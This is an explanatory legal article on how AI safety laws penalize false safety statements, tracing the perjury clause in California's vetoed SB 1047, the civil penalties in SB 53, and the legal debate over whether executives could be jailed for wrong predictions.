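# Perjury and false-statement penalties in AI safety legislation

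## What penalties can a law attach to a false safety statement?

Some AI safety laws and bills require companies that build the most powerful models to report to a government what they have done to keep those models safe. A false-statement penalty is the punishment for lying in such a report. Depending on the law, it can be prison for the executive who signed the report or a monetary penalty for the company.

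The best-known attempt to make lying in a safety statement a crime was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. It would have covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, that spent more than $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

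Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to certify in a signed statement to the government that they had met their safety duties. In the spring text, which *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, a senior officer had to sign the statement every year "under penalty of perjury", which makes a knowingly false written statement punishable like a lie under oath. Wiener removed the perjury clause before the final vote. SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in September 2025, has no such clause and relies on civil penalties.

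### Why governments rely on what developers report

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, including the training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, notes that much of this information stays undisclosed. Some of the secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets or keep a model secure, but it leaves officials without enough facts to judge a safety claim for themselves.

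The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. A regulator can try out a public chatbot, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The paper adds that a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model to show that a law applies to a company, but often has no authority to demand that figure until it has shown that the law applies. SB 53 does not require developers to register, so the state has to work out which companies the law covers.

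After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study how California should regulate these models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), warned that companies doing private research on the effects of their own products can end up knowing far more than the public does. It gave tobacco as a historical parallel. Cigarette makers hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounted in its analysis of SB 53.

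SB 53 addresses this by making reporting compulsory. The legislature's stated reason was that voluntary reports had been neither consistent nor sufficient, according to the text held as *California SB 53 September 2025* by AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws. The law's main duties apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model above the same 10^26 threshold, and the heaviest apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is their written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone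 is in imminent danger.

The developer writes all of these documents. SB 53 does not have the state test models, and the committee's analysis records that amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The state therefore relies on employees who speak up, whom the law protects from retaliation, and on penalties for companies that report falsely.

The federal government runs some tests of its own. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up classified assessments of models' cyber capabilities. The order also asks participating developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them, according to the same paper. The White House settled the details in August, according to Rozen's *US finalizes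 voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), but had still not released them to the public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

By December, "voluntary" no longer described federal oversight of frontier developers very well. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given these developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also wrote that a Senate bill requiring government approval before any release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. That bill and two others in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

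All this reduces the state's dependence on developers' word but does not end it. A government test of a model's hacking skill does not show whether the company carried out its own safety plan. An auditor can look into that, but mostly through records and access that the company provides.

### Perjury, false statements and civil penalties

Perjury is lying under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury. California's *Penal Code section 118* covers both. A public prosecutor, usually a county district attorney in California, brings the case and must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the speaker knew the statement was false. The usual punishment is prison. The maximum term is four years in California, according to the law firm Shouse Law, and five years under federal law.

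A false statement can be a crime even without an oath or special wording. The main federal example is section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code, which applies to matters within the federal government's authority. Federal prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the speaker intended to deceive and either knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) lists the ordinary maximum penalties as five years in prison and a fine of $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organization, though the fine can be higher if the lie brought a large gain or caused a large loss.

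A civil penalty is a sum of money that a court orders someone to pay in a non-criminal case. Under SB 53, only the state Attorney General can sue for one, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The law sets no special standard of proof for these suits, so the ordinary civil standard applies, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. The Attorney General need not prove that the company knew its statement was false. The company is not liable if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

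The difference in standards of proof can decide a case. Suppose the best evidence against an executive is an email telling her that some test results were missing, and she testifies that she never opened it. If her account seems somewhat unlikely but possible, a civil court can rule against the company, while a criminal jury has to acquit her.

Perjury is harder still to prove because one witness is not enough. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the model instruction that judges read to jurors, requires some evidence beyond a single person's testimony to find a statement false. The general federal perjury statute has a similar rule, but Section 1001 does not. In a perjury case, a former engineer's testimony that nobody ran the tests would therefore need support from something like a server log or a colleague.

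The laws also differ in whom they penalize. Federal courts have convicted corporations under section 1001, but rarely if ever for perjury, and the Congressional Research Service notes that in practice prosecutions over written statements under penalty of perjury seem to be confined to individuals. SB 53 instead penalizes the company. A single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it. An executive may reasonably worry much more about a small chance of prison than about a fine of that size on her employer, which is a large part of why both supporters and opponents took the perjury clause seriously.

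### The same lie under each law

In a hypothetical case, a company's safety protocol lists ten tests, but the company runs seven of them. The chief technology officer knows this and signs a document containing the sentence "we completed the tests in our protocol".

If California law allows her to make the certification under penalty of perjury, and the document includes those words, she has probably committed perjury. The prosecutor would charge her personally and would need to show that she knew about the three missing tests. Without the words "under penalty of perjury", there would be no perjury case, even though the statement would still be false.

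Section 1001 could apply to the same sentence in an ordinary letter if the letter went to a federal agency dealing with a matter within its authority. The lie would also have to be material, meaning capable of influencing the agency. A claim about whether safety tests took place would easily qualify if the agency was deciding what to do about the model. Both she and the company could face charges.

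Under SB 53, if a company made a false statement about safety tests that were part of its published framework, the Attorney General would sue the company for up to $1 million. The person who made the statement would face neither prison nor a criminal record. The ban covers any materially false or misleading statement a large developer makes about complying with its framework, so a statement in a blog post could break the law just as one in a document filed with the state could.

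The three differ further when the facts change slightly. If she believed the sentence because the head of testing had shown her a forged results table, she has committed neither crime, and the company has a good argument that her statement was honest and reasonable. If she sincerely assumed the tests were done but had no good grounds, her honest belief still protects her from a perjury conviction, and under section 1001 carelessness does not amount to deliberately avoiding the truth. But the company may well owe the civil penalty, because a sincere statement must also be reasonable.

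Or suppose the company deleted the three hardest tests from its protocol the day before she signed. The sentence would then be literally true. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* that a literally true answer cannot be perjury under the general federal statute, however deceptive it is. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, so a civil suit could still succeed.

### Punishing a lie and punishing a harm

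A law can punish a developer for what its model does as well as for false statements, and SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have done both. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have penalized a developer whose model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a first offense, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later offenses it was 30%. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

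A company can be liable for harm without being liable for a false statement, and vice versa. It might run all ten tests, report them accurately and release a model that later helps someone attack a power grid. It may owe a great deal for the harm, but it has not lied. Another company might skip three tests, lie about it and release a model that never hurts anybody. It owes nothing for harm but can still be punished for the lie. Under section 1001, for instance, prosecutors do not have to show that the false statement actually influenced anyone.

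A penalty for lying can apply before any disaster, and a court can often settle the case by comparing the company's statement with a test log. But it does nothing about a company that honestly describes poor safety work. A penalty for harm gives a company a reason to prevent harm whatever it has told the government, but it usually applies only after the damage is done. In a catastrophe, the damage might exceed anything the company could pay.

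SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and separately for lying about whether it did so, but has no penalty for harm as such. In the invented case, if the framework had promised all ten tests, the company would be liable for skipping three even if it had said nothing. The false sentence would be a second violation.

It is easy to distinguish lying from causing harm when a statement is about the past. "We completed the tests" is true or false when the executive signs it, whatever the model does later. "Our safeguards will prevent a catastrophe" is a prediction, and a later catastrophe would prove it wrong but would not by itself show that the signer lied. Much of the dispute over SB 1047's perjury clause was about which kind of statement executives would have to sign, and whether a prosecutor could treat a failed prediction as a lie.

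## What did SB 1047 ask executives to swear to?

In the first draft of SB 1047, from February 2024, the only statement a company had to make under penalty of perjury was about a model it had not trained yet. By June, the bill also required a senior executive to make the yearly certification under penalty of perjury. The certification had to describe how much harm the model might do, how likely the company's precautions were to fall short and what the executive had done to check, so it mixed plain facts with statements that were close to predictions.

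LegiScan's bill-tracking page for SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists twelve versions of the bill, from the one Wiener introduced on February 7 to the one that went to the governor in September. The table shows which certifications included the perjury wording in the main versions up to June.

| Version | Before training, to claim an exemption | After training or release | Every year |
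|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 and April 8 | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury wording | No perjury wording |
| April 16 and June 5 | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury |
| Committee proposal of June 18 | Exemption abolished | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury |

### How the perjury wording spread

As introduced, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) used the phrase "under penalty of perjury" only once. It applied to a company that concluded, before training began, that its model would be harmless enough to be exempt from most of the bill's requirements. The company had to submit "a certification under penalty of perjury that specifies the basis for that conclusion" to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created.

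A company that did not reach this conclusion had to certify every year that it was complying with the safety duties, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification. In the February version of the bill, this certification had no perjury wording. Readers of the official digest at the top of the bill could easily miss this, because the digest described the certification and said in the next sentence that the bill expanded the crime of perjury. That statement was accurate only because of the exemption filing, which the digest left out.

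The digest mentioned perjury because expanding the crime could give county prosecutors more work, and California's constitution requires the state to reimburse local agencies for costs that state laws impose on them. The bill relied on an exception for costs that arise from creating a new crime.

Attaching the heavier penalty to the exemption made some sense. A false claim of exemption would have removed most of the state's oversight of that model, whereas a company that filed every year had at least accepted the bill's duties.

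The California Legislature's April 8 print of SB 1047 still had no perjury wording in the yearly certification. The Legislature's April 16 amendment required the executive to sign "under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". It also added perjury wording to another certification, which a company had to file after testing a finished model.

This change of a few words had a large effect. Until April 16, a company could avoid any risk of perjury under the bill by not claiming that its model was harmless. After that, every company that trained a "covered model", meaning one above the bill's threshold, would have had to make at least one statement under penalty of perjury. The Senate passed the bill on May 21, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), with all three perjury clauses in it.

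### The exemption for models that did not exist yet

The April 16 amendment also renamed the pre-training finding from "positive safety determination" to "limited duty exemption". It made the finding optional by changing "shall determine" to "may determine".

To claim the exemption, a company had to conclude that its model would not have a "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. The term meant the ability to help cause one of a list of disasters, in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model:

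- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The company had to consider both the model it planned to release and later modifications, including fine-tuning (extra training that changes a finished model), and leave a margin for safety. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

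Until June, the company had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. In the June 5 version, the California Legislature replaced this with "reasonable assurance" and added a definition under which the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings, a Washington think tank, listed as false the claim that developers would have to prove or certify that "every possible use" of a model was safe. That correction is fair, and the June definition makes it hard to dispute. Critics had a somewhat stronger case under the spring wording, since excluding a possibility sounds close to ruling it out, even with "reasonably" in front.

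The bill's one shortcut let a company claim the exemption by comparing its model with either a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities or a model that already had an exemption. The company's model would have to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. But nobody has benchmark scores for a model before training it, so this too required a forecast. The June 5 amendment also created a drafting error, because the shortcut referred to benchmarks in the bill's definition of a covered model and the amendment deleted them.

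In the June 5 version, a company planning a large model would have gone through these steps:

1. Before training, it could decide that the exemption applied, certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and train the model without taking on the main safety duties.
2. If it did not claim the exemption, it had to put the safety duties in place first. Then it could train the model and had to test the result.
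3. After the tests, it had to file a certification under penalty of perjury with the methods, the results and its reasons for deciding whether the exemption applied after all. This was due within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after release.
4. If the model still did not qualify, the yearly certifications began.

The bill specified a signer only for the yearly certification. It required "the developer" to submit the other two documents but did not specify which person would sign them. This gap is strange because the clause's main threat was prison, and courts rarely, if ever, convict companies of perjury.

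### What happened after an honest mistake

The February bill had no protection for a company that claimed the exemption in good faith and turned out to be wrong. The April 8 version treated such a company as having complied if it both reported its error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary safety duties.

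The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the company found the mistake. Suppose a company finished training on June 1 and its staff discovered on June 20 that the model could give real help with a biological weapon. The company would remain in compliance if it reported the error by July 1 and switched the model off. If the staff discovered the problem on July 15, the clause would no longer protect the company, even if the original mistake was honest.

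A company that mistakenly claimed an exemption was also quite likely to discover the error late. The bill required testing of a finished model only if the model had no exemption, so a company that had claimed one before training would have found its error in time only if it chose to check.

The clause was narrower than its name suggests. It covered only mistakes about the exemption, and the bill had no similar clause for the yearly certification. It also determined only whether the company had complied with SB 1047's rules on the exemption, not whether the signer had committed perjury. A signer who honestly believed the statement had not committed perjury, whether the report came on day 29 or day 45.

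### Why the committee abolished the exemption

The exemption lasted until the bill reached the Assembly. In its analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing it and gave two reasons.

One concern was timing. The committee found it confusing that developers would assess a model before it existed, and it quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that a company can find out whether a model is dangerous only by training it in a controlled environment and testing it, but that the bill prohibited training until the company had found this out. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

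The first half of this argument is strong. Apart from the benchmark shortcut, it is hard to see what basis an honest executive could have offered for a claim about an untrained model's abilities, especially under penalty of perjury.

The second half misreads the bill, because the exemption was optional and a company without one could still train its model after putting the safety duties in place. The Chamber could have made a better case from one of those duties. A company could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. So even a company that never sought an exemption had to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist. From April 16, its executive would have had to certify compliance with that duty too.

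The bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. This reason would have applied even if a company claimed the exemption after thorough testing. Under the committee's version, every developer of a covered model would have to set up a safety program and assess the risks.

The committee removed the good-faith clause along with the exemption, because the clause no longer had a purpose. It also replaced the duty to refrain from training with a duty to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks. A company still had to look ahead to some extent, because it had to write its safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's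 term for the disasters it listed.

Under the changes, executives would no longer have to certify anything about the basis for an exemption, which was the most speculative of the statements. But the changes also lengthened the yearly certification and stopped companies from using an exemption to avoid it.

### The yearly certification, item by item

The committee's proposed text required the yearly certification for as long as the model, or any modified version the company controlled, remained in commercial or public use. It also required a company to certify its compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model.

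LegiScan lists further versions of the bill dated June 20 and July 3. The second came a day after the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill, according to Foley & Lardner. The main items seem to have changed little over the summer, since they appear in nearly the same words in the final bill, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces. The August amendments did remove the perjury wording.

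The next table sorts the statements an executive would have certified under the June text into facts, forecasts and judgments. A judgment applies a standard, such as "reasonable", that informed people can disagree about.

| What the executive would certify | Kind | What could show it was false |
|---|---|---|
| The company had filed its protocol, could shut the model down and had reported safety incidents within 72 hours | Fact | Filing records, system logs |
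| The safeguards were reasonable and the release posed no unreasonable risk | Judgment | Evidence of what she really thought, or of what careful developers do |
| The outcome of the company's risk assessment | Fact | The assessment itself |
| The nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might cause | Forecast | Internal documents with a different estimate |
| The risk that following the protocol would not prevent those harms | Forecast | Internal documents with a different estimate |
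| How she had verified compliance | Fact | Emails, and the outside parties she named |
| From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor | Fact | The auditor's records |

The first two rows come from a single phrase, "compliance with the requirements of this section". It is the shortest part of the certification but covered the most, because that section contained nearly all the bill's safety duties, from cybersecurity to incident reporting. Some of these duties were simple to check, but others depended on the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable", and an executive could not certify those without judging how much safety was enough.

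The committee made one of these judgments harder. Under the June 5 version, companies had to "refrain from" releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee thought this arguably required a company only to try its best, and proposed a flat ban on release whenever there "is an unreasonable risk". An executive certifying compliance would then be stating that no such risk existed, not just that the company had tried to avoid it.

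Until June, the item on critical harms called for the "nature and magnitude of hazardous capabilities" that the model possessed or might reasonably possess. Tests can reveal a capability because it is at least partly a fact about the model. The June text replaced capabilities with the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", which depend on what other people do with it. The final bill added "an assessment of" before this item, which more accurately presented it as a judgment.

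The item also covered copies of the model that other people had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 computing operations, so an executive would have had to estimate the harm from versions she had never seen. That limit was almost a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, and it doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety across such a wide range of changes. It responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the limit from 2027.

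The next item required the executive to assess the risk that the company's own protocol might be insufficient. It did not require her to state that the safeguards would work, although it sounds the most like a promise about the future. She could write that the safeguards might not stop a determined expert and still complete the item properly.

If an executive candidly described a serious chance of failure, a regulator could ask why she had also certified, in the same document, that the release posed no unreasonable risk. The Frontier Model Division was to review the certifications, publish summaries of its findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised her to write a mild, heavily qualified assessment, and the state would have learned less from it than the drafters hoped.

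In June, the bill added a requirement that the executive describe how she had verified compliance, which was probably the most useful item for catching a lie. She had to describe the materials she had reviewed and the testing that supported the certification, and give contact details for any third parties she relied on. This requirement replaced an item that would have let the Frontier Model Division demand any other information it found useful, so the agency could no longer add to the list of things executives had to certify.

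In the earlier hypothetical, the executive's company ran seven of its ten tests. If she had listed the test log among the materials she reviewed, she could hardly have claimed later that she did not know about the missing three. If she had relied on a forged table from the head of testing, the list would have shown that and supported her defense. An executive who had checked nothing would have had to admit it or invent a review, which would be a lie about the past that a prosecutor could check.

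## Could an executive have gone to prison for a wrong prediction?

An executive could not have gone to prison for a wrong prediction if she made it honestly. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that she knew her statement was false or knew she had no idea whether it was true. The second rule, from section 125 of the Penal Code, could have put an executive at real risk if she certified something she had never checked. Wiener and his leading critics didn't mention this rule when they argued about the perjury clause.

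### The jail claim and the replies to it

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, signed an open letter against SB 1047 in June 2024. Roughly 140 AI startups signed it too, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). They wrote that the perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and that no other product in the world faced such a standard of liability.

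Other opponents made similar claims. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* described a criminal who writes his own malicious code and uses an AI model only to write the harmless-looking email that delivers it. The industry group suggested that the model's developer might then face a perjury investigation, which it compared to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. A newsletter post, Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, noted that the Senate Appropriations Committee listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's main costs. This suggests the committee thought the bill might send someone to prison, but it doesn't show for which offense.

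Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded Google Brain, made a more careful argument in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The certification had to cover the harms a model might cause, and even leading researchers were unsure what those were. He asked how a team of developers could determine this and then declare under penalty of perjury that it had met the requirement. He also worried that a developer might adopt safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable, and that a few years later an aggressive prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were not. Ng, who noted that he is not a lawyer, suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show that they had no intent to lie.

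On July 1, 2024, Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* called the jail claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means intentionally lying to the government, for example on a driver's license application or a tax return, and that it does not include good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model, or "incorrect predictions about a model's performance".

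In its August 2 reply, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct but disputed the exact test. The firm argued that California's standard is "willfulness", meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. It also objected that what executives had to certify was vague, such as the risk that a safety protocol would not prevent critical harms. Executives would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and the firm warned that they might face criminal liability if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

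### What a prosecutor would have had to prove

For a written certification, the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction divides the crime in section 118 of the Penal Code into six elements, and the prosecutor must prove all of them:

1. The defendant certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permits this.
2. She willfully stated that the information was true even though she knew it was false.
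3. The information was material.
4. She knew that she was making the statement under penalty of perjury.
5. She intended to certify falsely.
6. She signed the document and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

Under the same instruction, jurors must acquit a defendant who actually believed her statement, even if she was mistaken.

*California Penal Code § 126* (2024) sets the sentence for perjury at two, three or four years. Since a change in 2011, most people serve such sentences in county jail instead of state prison, so Y Combinator's word "jail" was accurate. In *Yim v. Barr*, Judge Ikuta (2020) described three immigrants with California perjury convictions. One received three years for lying in court. The other two convictions involved false information given to the Department of Motor Vehicles under penalty of perjury, much like Wiener's example of a driver's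 license application.

Andreessen Horowitz took its definition of willfulness from two general jury instructions. It was partly right, because the perjury instruction also defines "willfully" as willingly or on purpose. But "willfully" is only one word in that instruction's second element, and the prosecutor must separately prove that the signer knew the statement was false and intended to certify falsely.

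The California Supreme Court has also given "willfully" a stronger meaning in perjury cases. In *People v. Hagen* (1998), a case about false tax returns, the state Attorney General argued that the word needed only its general meaning, a purpose or willingness to commit the act, and that this meaning also applied to perjury. Justice Werdegar disagreed and named perjury as one of the crimes for which the word means more than acting voluntarily.

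### Section 125 and statements made in ignorance

Section 125 of the California Penal Code makes "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" equivalent to a statement that one knows to be false.

A critic of SB 1047 could have used section 125 to make a better argument than Y Combinator did. Nobody knows for certain whether a prediction about an AI model will come true, so if an executive wrote without qualification that her company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, section 125 would seem to make that a knowing falsehood when she signed it, even if no catastrophe happened.

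A trial judge in the 1890s read the section almost that broadly. Carl Von Tiedeman, on trial for trying to record a forged deed, claimed that a woman posing as the landowner had fooled him. When shown a photograph and asked if it was the woman he had met, he answered "Certainly," and prosecutors charged him with perjury for it. The judge told the jury that if the photograph showed someone else, Von Tiedeman was guilty, because he could not have known something that was not so and he had not said "I think" or "I believe".

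The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *People v. Von Tiedeman* (1898). Justice Garoutte objected that these instructions would let a jury convict a person who was honestly mistaken. He gave the example of a witness who testifies that John Smith was somewhere on Saturday night, when the witness had seen him there on Sunday. The statement is false and unqualified, but it is not perjury if the witness believed it.

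Garoutte held that section 125 must be read with the word "willfully" in section 118. The speaker must have been aware of not knowing whether the statement was true, and must have intended others to accept it as fact. Someone who meets that test is guilty even if the statement turns out to be true.

Later judges kept this limit. Werdegar repeated Garoutte's test in 1998. Ikuta described section 125 as covering people who are "entirely ignorant" of whether their statement is true. She traced the principle to an old English case in which two witnesses swore to the value of goods they knew nothing about, and wrote that federal perjury law includes the same principle.

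One appellate decision gives limited support to the opposite view. Ralph Bass, on trial for possessing narcotics, testified that a particular doctor had prescribed them to him. The doctor testified that he had not met Bass before the case began. Bass later argued that he had been drunk at the time and had relied on what the prescription form said. In *People v. Bass* (1959), Justice Fourt upheld Bass's perjury conviction. He wrote that Bass had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury".

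Garoutte had quoted a treatise for the opposite rule, that recklessness is not perjury if the witness does not believe he is swearing falsely. Fourt's remark probably adds little to the risk for an honest executive, because he distinguished Bass's case from an honest mistake and thought Bass was determined to deceive the court. Fourt's court also could not overrule the state's Supreme Court.

A small gap remains for predictions. The witness in Garoutte's example thought he knew which night he had seen John Smith, but an executive may believe that her safeguards will hold while aware that she cannot know it. If she writes "our safeguards will prevent critical harm", a prosecutor could argue that she was conscious of not knowing. The argument would probably fail, because jurors must acquit anyone who actually believed their own statement. But the model wording for section 125, which judges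 read to a jury on request if the evidence supports it, omits Garoutte's requirement of conscious ignorance, so her lawyer would have to make sure the jury understood that requirement.

She could have avoided most of the problem by writing "we estimate" or "in our judgment", since section 125 applies only to unqualified statements. She could have worded much of SB 1047's certification this way, because much of it called for assessments. The main exception was the general statement that the company had complied with its safety duties.

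Wiener's letter did not mention section 125, and neither did Ng's letter, the part of Andreessen Horowitz's reply about perjury, or Brookings's later assessment of the debate.

### Four signers

The following invented cases assume that SB 1047 had become law with the certification in its June 2024 form.

Suppose a chief technology officer reads her model's test results and certifies that the risk of it enabling a major cyberattack is low. Eight months later, criminals use the model to black out a city. She has not committed perjury, because she believed her statement when she made it. The attack also doesn't prove that her estimate was wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

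It would be different if she had privately thought the risk was high. The court in *People v. Dixon* relied on earlier California decisions under which a person who swears he believes something he knows is untrue is as guilty as if he had sworn that it was true. The difficult part would be proving what she thought. In *Dixon*, the court accepted one witness who contradicted the underlying facts, along with other evidence that the defendant did not hold the belief. For a forecast, the best evidence might be an email in which she put the risk at 40% the day before she certified that it was low.

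In the earlier example, an executive certifies that her company ran ten safety tests when she knows it ran seven. Under section 124 of the California Penal Code, her perjury is complete once she delivers the document to "any other person", intending it to pass as true, so giving it to her own lawyer to file would be enough. If she signed it but left it in a drawer, she would not have committed perjury, although a prosecutor might try to charge an attempt. If she filed it and sent a correction a week later, jurors could treat the correction as a sign that she had not meant to lie, but they would not have to.

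She could not defend herself by saying she thought the three missing tests were unimportant. Under section 123, a false statement can be perjury even if the signer did not know it was material and it had no effect. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Kobrin* that the jury decides whether a statement was material. The model jury instruction's standard definition of "material" is written for court and legislative hearings, so the judge would have to give the jury a different one for a safety certification.

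The usual need for evidence beyond one witness's word would disappear if the executive admitted while testifying that nobody ran the missing tests.

The law is least clear about an executive who signs the certification without reading it. If she trusted her head of safety's assurance that it was accurate, she believed it and is not guilty, however careless she was. Garoutte quoted another treatise, under which an honest belief is not perjury even if "a little diligence" would have shown that it was wrong.

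But suppose nobody had told her anything about the contents and she signed just to finish the paperwork. She would have vouched for facts while aware that she knew nothing about them. That is close to what section 125 covers, so she could be guilty even if every sentence in the document was true.

Her lawyer could argue that she did not know she was signing under penalty of perjury, but this would be hard to believe if those words were directly above her signature. A better argument is that someone who has no idea what a document contains cannot intend to certify it falsely. The June text would have made that defense harder to make, because the certification had to describe how she had verified compliance. If her staff had drafted it, it would probably have described a review she knew she had never done, even if she did not know the description was there.

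A true sentence can hide a bad result. For example, an executive might write that her model "passed nine tests for biological weapons risk" and leave out a tenth test, which the model failed.

California courts follow the rule from *Bronston* that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. In *Cabe v. Superior Court* (1998), a judge had asked a prospective juror whether he or anyone in his immediate family had ever been arrested. He answered that one of his sons had been, which was true, but left out his own arrest. Justice Boren ordered the trial court to set aside the perjury charge, reasoning that the judge should have asked a clearer question or followed up.

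That reasoning fits a written certification less well, because nobody asks the executive follow-up questions at signing. But in an older case, a court reached the same result for a written document. *The whole truth* (2019), by Michael Raphael, a justice of the California Court of Appeal, describes the case. A man who applied to Los Angeles County for aid in the early 1930s listed some property and income in an affidavit but left out other funds. The court held that failing to state a fact was not perjury.

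So the sentence about nine tests would probably not be perjury by itself. A prosecutor would have two other options. The first is to argue that silence was a false answer. In one case, a judge asked prospective jurors whether anyone knew the defendant, and the defendant's brother-in-law kept his hand down. An appeals court held that a jury could treat his silence as a false "no", and Boren agreed because the judge had explained what silence would mean. Similarly, if the state had issued a form telling companies to list every failed test, or to leave the space blank if there were none, a blank space might count as a false answer.

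The other possibility is the general statement of compliance. The June text required the certification to include the outcome of the company's risk assessment. If the executive knew that leaving out the failed test broke this requirement, her statement that the company had complied with the section would be a lie.

### Who was right

Y Combinator was wrong about the law. An executive could have committed perjury only by making a false statement, and failing to anticipate misuse is not one. Y Combinator's comparison with product liability was also mistaken, because the penalty did not depend on what the product did. The Chamber of Progress made the same mistake in its comparison with a Ford Mustang. A closer comparison would be a Ford executive who swore that the car had passed crash tests when she knew that Ford had never run them.

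Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion and listed the jail claim among four significant misrepresentations of SB 1047. It considered lying separately and suggested that a deliberate lie about a safety plan might deserve criminal punishment, given the scale of the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

Wiener was right about honest mistakes and failed predictions, but he slightly overstated his case when he wrote that criminal liability was "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government". Section 125 also covers a person who states something as fact while knowing that she has no idea whether it is true. Most people would probably call that dishonest, but it is not necessarily an intentional lie.

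Andreessen Horowitz had a fair point about the bill's wording, which would have required executives to make judgment calls with little guidance on how much detail the state expected. But the firm's main example was weak, because an executive who left out a remote danger she honestly thought too unlikely to mention would not have committed perjury. California courts are reluctant to treat even deliberate omissions as perjury.

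Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, complained in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that the rules could change "overnight". A later change to the vague standards could have created new duties for a company, but it could not have turned an earlier certification into perjury, because perjury depends on what the signer knew and intended at the time.

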